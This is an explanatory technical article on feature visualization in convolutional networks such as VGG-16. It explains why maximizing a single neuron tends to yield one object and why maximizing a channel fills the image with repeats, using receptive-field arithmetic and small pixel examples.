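# Neuron, channel and whole-layer objectives in feature visualization

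## What is maximized when a neuron, a channel or a layer is visualized?

Feature visualization is a family of interpretability methods for studying what happens inside neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses some part of a trained network, and a program builds an image that drives that part to a high value. The image is evidence of what the part responds to. If it fills up with curved black lines, for example, the part may detect curved black lines.

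Feature visualization can target a single neuron, a channel, or a whole layer of the network. A channel is a set of neurons that all apply the same test at different places in the image. Visualizing one neuron tends to produce one object. A channel tends to produce a pattern that repeats across the image, and a whole layer produces a mixture that depends on the starting image. Much of this follows from the exact quantity being maximized, which is defined in terms of what a layer computes.

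### The output of a convolutional layer

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new grid of numbers from the one before it. A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the input number under it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then slides the filter one step along and repeats this with the same weights. Finally, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative total with zero.

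Suppose a filter with weights −1 and +1 slides along a row of six pixels, 0 0 5 5 0 0. At each position it computes how much brighter a pixel is than its left neighbour, which gives 0, 5, 0, −5, 0. The ReLU then changes the −5 to 0, leaving 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. The remaining 5 indicates the left edge of the bright bar, and its position in the row shows where that edge is.

Real layers apply many filters side by side, and each filter produces its own grid. The running example here is the 16-layer VGG network, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). Its input is 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Every filter covers 3 × 3 positions and moves one position at a time, and padding keeps the grid from shrinking. Between blocks of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest number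 in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the width and height. After four halvings, the grids in the last block are 14 × 14. Each layer in that block has 512 filters, so it outputs an array of 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers.

Write $a[x,y,z]$ for the entry at position $(x,y)$ that filter $z$ produces. With $h$ for the output of the layer below, $w_z$ for the weights of the filter and $b_z$ for its bias,

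$$a[x,y,z] = \max\Big(0,\; b_z + \sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1}\sum_{c=1}^{512} w_z[i,j,c]\; h[x+i,\,y+j,\,c]\Big).$$

The sum runs over 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. These weights are called "shared" because they depend only on $z$, while the position appears only in $h$.

The whole array is the layer output. A neuron is one entry in the array, at one position in one channel, and its activation is the number in that entry for a given image. A channel is the set of all 196 neurons that apply the same filter, and their activations, laid out on the 14 × 14 grid, form a feature map. "Unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) suggests picturing the layer output as a cube, with position along two axes and the channel along the third. One can cut the cube into single cells, 512 flat sheets (the feature maps),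 or 196 columns that each hold all 512 activations at one position.

### Receptive field, stride and equivariance

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect it. It grows with depth: two stacked 3 × 3 layers have a receptive field 5 pixels wide and three have one 7 pixels wide. Pooling speeds the growth up, because every later step then covers more pixels. The general formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) is

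$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1},$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$ and $s_l$ the step by which it moves. For the last convolutional layer of the 16-layer VGG network the sum comes to 196 pixels, most of the width of the image. (That the feature map also has 196 positions is a coincidence.) The figure overstates what matters in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and that the effective receptive field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

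The stride is the distance in image pixels between the receptive fields of adjacent neurons in a feature map. Four halvings make it 16 pixels in the running case. Two neighbouring neurons of the last layer thus have receptive fields 196 pixels wide that lie 16 pixels apart, and they share 180 pixels of width. (Many texts use "stride" for the step of a single layer and call the accumulated distance the effective stride.)

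Translation equivariance means that shifting the image shifts the feature map by a corresponding amount. It follows from the shared weights. In the toy example, moving the bar one pixel to the right changes the input to 0 0 0 5 5 0 and the output after the ReLU to 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, which is the same response one place further right. In a network with pooling, the relation is exact only for some shifts. A shift of 16 pixels moves the feature map of the running case by one position, but a shift of 5 pixels has no exact counterpart on the coarser grid. Padding also disturbs the relation near the border.

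### Activation maximization

Training a network means adjusting its weights, a little at a time, so that its answers improve. Activation maximization uses the same machinery but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The program starts from an image of random noise, $x_0$, and runs it through the network to get the activation $a(x_0)$. It then computes the gradient, which states for each of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. It moves every pixel value a small step in the favourable direction and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

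$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

with $\epsilon$ for the step size. The program stops after a set number of steps, or when the activation passes some threshold.

The result is easiest to see for a first-layer neuron. Before the ReLU, its activation is a linear function of the pixels, $a(x) = w\cdot x + b$, so the gradient is $w$ at every step. The image drifts towards a copy of the filter, and the activation grows without limit as the contrast increases. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) therefore fixed the image's norm (its overall size) at a value $\rho$. The best image is then $\rho\, w/\lVert w\rVert$, a picture of the filter. Deeper layers have no such closed-form solution. The activation as a function of the image can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs one of them, so the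 result can depend on the starting image.

When a neuron's total is negative, the ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to the image leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and the ascent cannot begin. Maximizing the total before the ReLU avoids this problem. Erhan and colleagues defined the activation this way, and the layer names in the tutorial for Lucid, a widely known feature visualization library, end in "pre_relu".

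On a deep network, ascent without further constraints usually produces an image that looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one that an image classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which no person would find a pepper. This happens partly because 150,528 pixel values can change to raise one number, and most combinations of pixel values do not resemble a photograph. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to another cause, which is that pooling, and filters that move by more than one position, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. Researchers therefore use regularization, meaning constraints and tricks that keep unnatural high-frequency noise out of the image. They may subtract a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly at random before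 each step, so that only patterns that still raise the score after such changes build up. Regularization usually lowers the final score. In the Lucid tutorial, the same objective reached about 2,420 after 512 steps without random transformations and about 1,151 with the default ones (one run each). The highest-scoring image is therefore not the one people want to look at, and any published picture reflects the regularization as well as the network.

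### The three objectives

The objective is the quantity that the program maximizes by gradient ascent. It can be any sufficiently smooth function of the layer's output. The three common objectives, for a neuron, a channel and a whole layer, differ in how much of that output they cover.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | Activations covered, of 14 × 14 × 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a[x,y,z]$, with $x$, $y$ and $z$ fixed | 1 |
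| Channel | $\frac{1}{196}\sum_{x,y} a[x,y,z]$, with $z$ fixed | 196 |
| Layer | $\sum_{x,y,z} a[x,y,z]^2$ | 100,352 |

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first channel has the activations 3, 0, 1, 0 and the second has 0, 2, 0, 0. The neuron objective for the first entry of the first channel is 3, the channel objective for the first channel is 1, and the layer objective is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. If the image changes so that the last neuron of the first channel rises from 0 to 3, the neuron objective stays at 3, the channel objective rises to 1.75, and the layer objective rises to 23. If the last neuron of the second channel rises from 0 to 3 instead, the layer objective again rises to 23, but the neuron and channel objectives stay the same, so gradient ascent on either of them would not favor this change.

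*Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines the channel objective as a sum over positions, while *Native Objectives*, part of the manual for Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, defines it as a mean. The two differ by a constant factor, 196 in the running example, so the same image maximizes both. The factor does change the effective step size and, if there is a penalty, the penalty's relative weight.

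The layer objective varies more. *Feature Visualization* uses the squared form and calls it the DeepDream objective, after the Google software of that name. But in Salesforce's *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*, a guide to another library, the "layer" objective is the layer's average output, without squares. Two pictures labeled "layer" may therefore come from different calculations.

Few people use the neuron objective to survey a network, even though it looks like the most precise of the three. One reason is the number of neurons. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues consider tens of thousands of neurons too much information for a reader, and even hundreds of channels can be overwhelming. Molnar recommends channels for the same reason, though by his count InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, already has over 5,000 of them.

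### How the three choices arose

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in June 2009, for single units. They tested it on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Their networks had no convolutional layers, so they did not have to choose between a neuron and a channel. Most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same picture, but this was not true for patches 20 pixels wide. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, December 2013) applied the method to a convolutional classifier of photographs. It maximized the score of a class, which is also a single number with no position in the image, minus a penalty on large pixel values. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced whole-layer objectives in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post of June 2015. They first turned noise into images of bananas, then enhanced whatever features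 a chosen layer detected in a photograph. Two weeks later they published example code as *DeepDream* (2015), the name still used for the method. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article in the online journal Distill, presented neuron, channel and layer objectives together and used the channel objective for most of its images.

### The word "neuron"

"Feature Visualization" often calls a channel a neuron. The caption to its opening example describes an image that activates "a particular neuron" and identifies the neuron as unit 11 of the layer mixed4a, without giving a position. This usage is common. Nguyen and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Molnar's formulas distinguish neurons from channels, but one of his figures shows "neuron 484" in a layer of InceptionV1.

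The Lucid tutorial can mislead readers because it uses the word "neuron" for a channel objective. Its first example, with the comment "Visualizing a neuron is easy!", passes the program the text "mixed4a_pre_relu:476". According to the manual for Lucent, text of the form "layer:n" becomes the channel objective for channel n. The tutorial's next example, for "another neuron", calls the channel objective by name. Both pictures therefore come from maximizing a channel's average over every position in the feature map, rather than the activation of one neuron.

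Lucent has a separate function for the neuron objective, which uses the centre of the feature map unless a position is given. A 14 × 14 grid has no exact centre, so the function uses the lower right of the four middle neurons, in the eighth row and eighth column. When a caption doesn't make clear whether a neuron or a channel was visualized, readers can usually tell from how the target is identified. A layer name and one number identify a channel, but a neuron in a convolutional layer also needs a position.

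## Why does maximizing one neuron tend to produce a single object?

A neuron's activation depends only on the pixels in its receptive field and their positions within it. Gradient ascent therefore builds one pattern in one place, and a second copy elsewhere in the image would not raise the activation. This follows exactly from the arithmetic for a single linear filter, but in deeper layers it is only a tendency, with some exceptions.

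### One linear filter

Take a first-layer neuron before the ReLU, and ignore the bias, which is the same for every image. Let $W$ be an array the size of the whole image that holds the filter's weights inside the neuron's receptive field and zeros everywhere else. The activation is then

$$a(x) = W\cdot x = \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $W$ and the image $x$, both treated as long vectors. If the norm of the image is fixed at $\rho$, only the angle can change, and the activation is highest when $\theta$ is zero. The best image is therefore $\rho\,W/\lVert W\rVert$. It shows the filter inside the receptive field and zero everywhere else, which is a uniform grey if pixel values count up and down from mid-grey.

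For example, on a row of six pixels, one neuron of the filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts the second pixel from the third. The bright bar 0 0 5 5 0 0 gives this neuron an activation of 5. Among images with the same norm as the bar (about 7.1), 0 −5 5 0 0 0 gives the highest activation, 10. The bar does worse because half of its energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) is in the fourth pixel, outside the neuron's receptive field.

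The same example shows why the pattern does not repeat. Adding a second copy of the edge, as in 0 −5 5 0 −5 5, leaves the activation at 10 but raises the norm to 10. To get back to a norm of 7.1, both copies must fade to about 3.5, and the activation falls to 7.1. Moving the single copy one pixel to the right, to 0 0 −5 5 0 0, is worse still, since the activation drops to −5. (A channel objective also counts the neurons that respond to the second copy, so there repeats do pay.)

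Trained networks behave as the derivation predicts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that regularized activation maximization in the first layer produces images nearly identical to the filters.

### Pixels outside the receptive field

The derivation fixes the norm of the image, but many programs do not, so the result outside the receptive field depends on the program. A first-layer neuron of the 16-layer VGG network has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, so at most 27 of the 150,528 entries in the gradient are nonzero. Plain gradient ascent therefore leaves all the other pixel values unchanged. If the program starts from noise, that noise remains outside the receptive field.

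Two common additions to the optimization remove the noise around the object. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed norm after every step, so the surrounding noise fades as the pattern gets stronger. A penalty on large pixel values has a similar effect. If it removes 1 percent of each value per step, less than 1 percent of the original noise remains after 512 steps. In both cases, the grey around the object comes from the program and is not evidence about the neuron.

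Other settings can spread the pattern beyond the receptive field. *Feature Visualization* makes its images by adjusting the strengths of waves that each span the whole image, instead of adjusting separate pixels. A step that strengthens the pattern inside the receptive field can therefore also change pixels outside it. *Feature Visualization* also shifts the image at random by up to 16 pixels before each step, so the receptive field covers a slightly different part of the image each time.

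### How the receptive field grows with depth

For neurons in every later convolutional layer, the gradient is also zero outside the receptive field. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to the neuron. A pixel outside the receptive field has no such path, so its gradient is exactly zero whatever the weights are.

To find how large the receptive field is, one can start from a single neuron and work back towards the image. Let $r_l$ be the width of the region in the output of layer $l$ that can affect the neuron. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives the recursion

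$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

where $k_l$ is again the width of the window and $s_l$ its step. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one position at a time adds 2 to the width. A 2 × 2 pooling window that moves two positions at a time doubles it.

The layers of the VGG network have names such as conv4_3, for the third convolutional layer in the fourth block. For a neuron in conv1_2, there are two 3 × 3 filters on the way back to the image, so the width goes from 1 to 3 to 5 pixels. For a neuron in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, the widths are

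$$1, 3, 5, 7 \;\to\; 14, 16, 18, 20 \;\to\; 40, 42, 44, 46 \;\to\; 92, 94, 96 \;\to\; 192, 194, 196.$$

Each arrow is a pooling layer. The same steps give 40 pixels for conv3_3 and 92 for conv4_3, which match the figures for this network in *Richer Convolutional Features for Edge Detection* (2016).

These widths are upper limits on the size of the pattern. In an image 224 pixels wide, maximizing a conv1_2 neuron can change a patch of only 5 × 5 pixels, enough for an edge or a spot of colour. The patch covers about 3 percent of the image's area for a conv3_3 neuron, 17 percent for a conv4_3 neuron, and 77 percent for a conv5_3 neuron. "Single object" is therefore a loose description, because the object is a line or a blob in early layers, and only later layers have room for an animal's head.

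People's descriptions of units in different layers fit this. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed paid workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit and asked them to name what the regions had in common. They studied two networks with the same design, one trained on objects and one on scenes. In both, units for simple elements and colours were more common in early layers, and units for objects and scenes were more common in later layers. In the network trained on objects, units for object parts were most common around the fourth convolutional layer.

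In many newer networks, the receptive field is larger than the image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives 483 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for that of Inception v3. The zero-gradient argument doesn't rule out any part of the image for a neuron near the middle of such a layer, so if maximizing that neuron still produces one compact object, there must be another reason.

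### The effective receptive field

One such reason is that influence peaks at the centre of the receptive field, which Luo and colleagues explain by counting routes. Suppose three layers each apply a filter three positions wide, with all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU. Along one dimension, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from those pixels to the neuron are

$$1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 3,\ 1.$$

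When every weight is 1, these counts are also the gradient, so the centre pixel has seven times the influence of a pixel at either end. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre has 49 times the influence of a corner.

As layers are added, the counts approach a Gaussian curve. For $n$ layers with filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

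With 20 layers of width 3, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide but the standard deviation is only about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95 percent of the influence lies within 7 or 8 pixels of the centre. With 80 layers, the receptive field is almost four times as wide, at 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles. The region with a noticeable influence, which Luo and colleagues call the effective receptive field, therefore takes up a smaller and smaller share of the theoretical one. (Terminology varies: *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole theoretical region.)

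Real networks have unequal weights, ReLUs and pooling, so the formula applies to them only roughly. Luo and colleagues found nearly Gaussian effective receptive fields in networks with random weights and ReLUs. They also studied a network trained to label street scenes. Its top layer had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels across, but the effective one was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, less than a third of the theoretical width.

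Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, measured the width of the region that affects activations at each layer of the VGG network. They covered small patches of 300 images, one patch at a time, and recorded how much the activations changed. They then counted the pixels where the change was at least the average for the receptive field, and took the square root of that count as the width.

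| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured effective width (pixels) | Effective share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_2 | 14 | 9.8 | 49% |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 25.4 | 40% |
| conv4_3 | 92 | about 54 | about 34% |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 104.2 | 28% |

The widths depend on the threshold, so the downward trend in the last column is more informative than any single number. Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap with a similar method. In their networks, the last pooling layer had a theoretical width of 195 pixels and an actual width averaging about 70 pixels, with a spread of about 20.

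All these figures describe how much pixels influence a neuron on ordinary or random inputs. Whether the optimized pattern shrinks to the area of strong influence depends on the constraint on the image. In the seven-pixel example with a fixed norm, the best image is proportional to the gradient, so the pattern fades to one seventh of the centre's contrast at the end pixels. If each pixel is instead limited to a range such as −1 to +1, the best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to +1, however small the weight, and the pattern fills the whole theoretical receptive field at full contrast. In practice, ascent stops after a limited number of steps, and penalties suppress pixels that contribute little. The object is therefore usually smaller than the theoretical receptive field, though this isn't guaranteed.

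### Where the object appears

The neuron objective needs a position, which determines where in the image the object appears. Lucent's default position is at or near the centre.

Neurons near the centre of the feature map are a good choice because their receptive fields can fit entirely inside the image. Suppose the pixel columns are numbered from 0 to 223 and the columns of the feature map from 0 to 13. For a conv5_3 neuron in column $u$ of the feature map, the formulas in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* put the left edge of the receptive field at pixel $16u - 90$. Lucent's default neuron, in the eighth column, has $u = 7$, so its receptive field runs from pixel 22 to pixel 217, slightly right of the centre of the image. The same holds vertically. For $u = 6$ the receptive field runs from pixel 6 to pixel 201, and for every other column it extends past the edge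 of the image. Only the middle four of the 196 neurons in this feature map therefore have a receptive field that lies entirely inside the image.

At the other extreme, the top left neuron's receptive field starts at pixel −90, so 90 of its 196 columns contain only padding, which gradient ascent cannot change. At most the 106 × 106 pixels in the top left corner of the image can affect the neuron, so the optimized image may show a cropped or altered version of what a central neuron would give.

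In earlier layers the choice matters less because the receptive fields are smaller. The default neuron's receptive field in conv4_3 spans pixels 70 to 161. Choosing its right-hand neighbour moves the receptive field 8 pixels to the right, and by translation equivariance the pattern should move with it.

### How much the starting image matters

For a linear neuron, the starting image does not affect what gradient ascent adds, because the gradient is the same for every image. *DeepDream at the Neuron Level* (Fu, 2023) tested how far this holds in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. Fu chose single neurons over channels partly because few real images contain the same feature at every position.

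Fu ran gradient ascent twice for each unit. One run started from a blank image, with every value at zero. The other started from the unit's "top patch", the piece of a photograph that had produced its strongest response among 50,000 ImageNet images. Fu then subtracted the top patch from the second result, so that both pictures showed only what gradient ascent had added.

In the first layer, the two pictures were nearly identical. For a unit in the second layer, they were still similar, and both showed a bright, ball-shaped object towards the left of the receptive field. For a unit in the fourth layer, they no longer resembled each other and were harder to interpret. The correlation between the two results was perfect in the first layer and dropped sharply after that.

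The ReLU explains why the results can diverge. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds up two first-layer neurons, one for each direction of an edge:

$$a = \max(0,\; x_3 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_3).$$

If the third pixel starts out slightly brighter than the second, only the first term is active, and gradient ascent makes the third pixel brighter and the second darker. If the second pixel starts out brighter, the opposite happens. The two runs produce opposite images that activate the neuron equally strongly. Deep layers depend on thousands of terms that switch on or off in this way, and a photograph activates a different set of them than a blank image does.

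Fu's correlations probably overstate the difference, though. Fu is unsure whether correlation is a valid measure here, and there are at least two reasons to doubt it. Correlation compares the images pixel by pixel, so the same object shifted by a few pixels can score low. The subtraction also removes whatever the top patch already contained. If the patch showed a dog's face, gradient ascent from the patch might only add contrast around the eyes, while gradient ascent from a blank image would have to produce the whole face. The two differences could then look different even if both final images showed a dog.

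The result is also compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' report that runs from different random images often converge to similar results. Random noise images resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a photograph, so they may all lead to the same peak. Agreement between several random starts therefore shows that one pattern is easy to reach from noise, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else.

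### When one neuron does not give one object

Some neurons respond to a texture, and their pictures show that texture throughout the receptive field. This can happen even with a linear filter. If its weights are −1, +1, −1, +1, the image that maximizes its output is a set of stripes. Maximizing one neuron confines the stripes to its receptive field but cannot turn them into an object with an outline.

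A large receptive field can also hold several pieces of an object. Nguyen and colleagues found that many images made to maximize a classifier's "bell pepper" output, which depends on the whole image, show several scattered segments of pepper instead of one pepper. They suggest that the network may have learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin, or that pixel-by-pixel changes may more easily add another patch of skin than form one coherent pepper. One remedy, from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), is to concentrate the changes near the centre of the image. This produces more coherent objects, but the single object is then partly a result of the remedy and not only of the network.

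Even a clear single object may be only one of several patterns that activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes a simple run for unit 143 of the layer mixed4a that produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. A second run optimized several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which rewards the images for differing in which channels are active together. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way. They all had the texture of fur, and one of the real images that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

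The same method produced several kinds of ball for a unit in a later layer, mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 of mixed4e. These units are channels, but the same applies to single neurons, since all the neurons in a channel share a filter. The diversity term can also add unrelated details, such as the eyes in the article's example, because it pushes the images to differ.

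## Why does maximizing a channel fill the image with repeats?

All the neurons in a channel share one filter, so a pattern that activates one of them will activate any other if it appears in that neuron's receptive field. Each extra copy of the pattern can therefore raise the channel objective, until the copies start to interfere with each other. Lucent's manual briefly gives this explanation and attributes the repeats to translation equivariance. Without the ReLU, extra copies would add nothing to the objective. The overlap between receptive fields also affects how far apart the copies end up.

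### A sum of gradients

Let $a_p(x)$ be the activation of the channel's neuron at position $p$ when the network processes image $x$. If the channel objective is a sum over positions, as in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023), its gradient is the sum of the single-neuron gradients:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_p a_p(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial a_p(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each term on the right is the change that the neuron objective at position $p$ would make to the image. In the last convolutional layer of the 16-layer VGG network, one step on the channel objective is therefore the sum of 196 single-neuron steps.

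Equivariance makes these terms alike. Let $S_p$ shift an image so that the content of neuron 0's receptive field moves to neuron $p$'s, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient for neuron 0. Away from the border,

$$\frac{\partial a_p(x)}{\partial x} = S_p\, g(S_{-p}\,x).$$

For a linear first-layer neuron, $g$ is the filter itself whatever the image contains, so every position contributes an identical copy of the filter in its own place. In deeper layers, $g$ also depends on what is already in the receptive field, so the copies in a channel picture can differ in detail. The earlier neuron that responds to edges in either direction is an example of this dependence.

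The gain from an extra copy depends on the constraint on the image. In the earlier example of an edge filter and an image of fixed norm, adding a second copy lowered a single neuron's activation from 10 to 7.1. The channel objective counts both copies, so its total rises from 10 to 14.1. In general, $n$ separate copies each have $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original contrast, and the total grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the program limits the range of each pixel instead of the norm, every copy can keep its full contrast, and the total grows by a factor of $n$.

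With a negative bias, adding copies can lower the channel objective. Suppose one full-contrast copy gives a neuron a total of 10 before a bias of −4 is added. If the image's norm is fixed, $n$ copies give $10\sqrt{n} - 4n$, which is 6.0 for one copy, 6.1 for two and 5.3 for three. The best image then has only two copies, even if there is room for more. With a bias of −2, the best image has six copies.

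### Why the ReLU matters

Now take a first-layer channel without the ReLU or the bias, and let the image wrap around, so that the first pixel in a row also follows the last. As the filter slides along, every pixel meets every weight exactly once. The sum over positions is therefore

$$\sum_p\sum_i w_i\,x_{p+i} = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big).$$

Only the total brightness of the image affects this sum. The gradient is the same for every pixel, so gradient ascent brightens or darkens the whole image evenly. For a fixed norm, the best image is uniform. If the weights add up to zero, as −1 and +1 do, every image scores zero. The gradient still contains a copy of the filter for every position, but the copies overlap and cancel.

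Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, met the same problem when they designed a network from wavelets, which are small wave-shaped filters whose weights add up to zero. The average response of such a filter is zero for every image, and any further linear step that treats all positions alike leaves it at zero. They therefore took the absolute value of each response before averaging. The ReLU has nearly the same effect. Let $r_p$ be the responses of a zero-sum filter with no bias. Their sum is zero, so the positive responses add up to as much as the negative ones, and

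$$\sum_p \max(0, r_p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p |r_p|.$$

If a neuron's total is negative before the ReLU, its gradient is zero, so it no longer cancels the pattern that activates its neighbour.

This affects published pictures, because the Lucid tutorial maximizes activations before the ReLU. Repeats still appear in deeper layers, since the ReLUs in the layers below still apply. But the sum over positions does simplify for the last filter. If $\bar h_c$ is the mean of channel $c$ in the layer below, the channel's mean before the ReLU is, apart from border effects,

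$$b + \sum_c \Big(\sum_i w[i,c]\Big)\,\bar h_c.$$

Summing a channel's values over all positions before the ReLU discards where the weights sit within the last filter. Suppose that one channel in the layer below outputs 1 at each eye and another outputs 1 at each nose. A filter adds the eye value on its left to the nose value on its right, with a bias of −1. After the ReLU, the neuron fires only when an eye is on the left and a nose is on the right. Before the ReLU, the sum over positions depends only on the number of eyes and noses, not on their arrangement. A channel picture made before the ReLU could therefore contain both parts without showing which side each belongs on. The neuron objective keeps that information because it doesn't sum over positions.

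### An example with eight pixels

A row of eight pixels, each 0 or 1, is small enough to check by hand. The row wraps around, and the channel applies the filter (−1, +1) followed by a ReLU. A neuron fires, with an activation of 1, wherever a 0 is followed by a 1.

| Row | Neurons that fire | Channel sum |
|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | 0 | 0 |
| 00001111 | 1 | 1 |
| 00110011 | 2 | 2 |
| 01010101 | 4 | 4 |

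No row scores above 4, since each firing neuron needs its own pair of pixels and eight pixels make only four pairs. Of the 256 possible rows, only 01010101 and the same row shifted by one pixel, 10101010, score 4.

The neuron objective, by contrast, constrains only two pixels. The chosen neuron reaches its maximum of 1 when the first pixel in its receptive field is 0 and the second is 1. The other six pixels can each be 0 or 1, so 64 rows reach this maximum, including the alternating row 01010101. Both objectives target the same feature, a step from dark to light, but the channel objective determines the whole row apart from a shift.

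### What sets the spacing

In the first example, the copies fit side by side without conflict. A wider filter, with weights −1, −1, +1, +1, behaves differently. Its strongest response to pixels of 0 or 1 is 2, for the pattern 0011, but repeating that pattern three times is not the best way to fill a row of twelve pixels.

| Row | Activations after the ReLU | Channel sum |
|---|---|---|
| 010101010101 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
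| 001100110011 | 2 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 6 |
| 000111000111 | 1 2 1 0 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 | 8 |
| 000000111111 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 |

The row with two repeats scores 8, the maximum for a row of twelve such pixels. The peak activation is 2 in both this row and the row with three repeats. The two-repeat row scores higher because its stripes are wider, so the neurons on either side of each peak also fire, at half strength. With three repeats, those neighbours get as much brightness under their negative weights as under their positive ones, so their activation is zero.

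The spacing is a compromise, because copies interfere with their neighbours if they are too close together and waste space if they are too far apart. The filter compares two pixels with the next two, but the stripes in the best row are three pixels wide, so their width is a misleading guide to what the filter detects. The best pattern also depends on the width of the image. On a row of eight pixels, two repeats of 0011 and a single 00001111 tie at 4.

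The stripes are also misleading because the filter responds to only half of their edges. It responds to the step from dark to light in each repeat, but not to the step from light back to dark, which is there because the row has to return to dark before another copy can begin.

Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to separate features from by-products in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*. They maximized the summed activation of single channels in a small VGG-like network that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. To find the parts of an image that mattered, they ran the finished image through the network again, enlarged the channel's feature map to the size of the image, and dimmed the image wherever the activation was low. They then checked that the dimmed image still produced a similar feature map. On the twelve-pixel row, this method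 would keep the steps from dark to light and dim the steps from light to dark. The images still became harder to interpret beyond the sixth of the network's ten convolutional layers, and a few similar patterns dominated most of them.

### Overlap in a real network

Receptive fields overlap far more in a trained network than in these examples. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the width and stride of the receptive fields in every layer of the 16-layer VGG network. In conv4_3, they are 92 pixels wide with a stride of 8, so a pixel far from the border lies in 92/8 = 11.5 receptive fields in each direction on average, or about 132 in total. The table below gives the same calculation for the last convolutional layer of each block. Its last column shows how many complete receptive fields fit into a 224-pixel image without overlapping.

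| Layer | Neurons per channel | Receptive fields covering an interior pixel | Non-overlapping receptive fields that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 50,176 | 25 | 1,936 |
| conv2_2 | 12,544 | 49 | 256 |
| conv3_3 | 3,136 | 100 | 25 |
| conv4_3 | 784 | about 132 | 4 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | about 150 | 1 |

In conv1_2, nearly two thousand copies fit without touching. In conv5_3, there isn't room for even two separate copies that fill the whole receptive field. The effective receptive fields are smaller, so the last column undercounts the copies that fit. With the widths that Xiang and colleagues measured, its last three numbers become 64, 16 and 4, which still fall with depth. A conv5_3 channel averages 196 activations, but only a handful of them come from largely separate parts of the image.

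For a conv4_3 channel, the gradient at an interior pixel is therefore a sum of about 132 terms, many of which may disagree. Noise in the starting image gives some neurons a lead. As gradient ascent strengthens the pattern at one position, it can also reduce the activation of neurons nearby. In the twelve-pixel example, a perfect 0011 under one neuron gives the neuron two positions further right a total of −2, and the ReLU then removes that neuron from the gradient. (If the program maximizes activations before the ReLU, such a neuron still counts, although ReLUs in earlier layers can still switch off parts of the pattern it responds to.)

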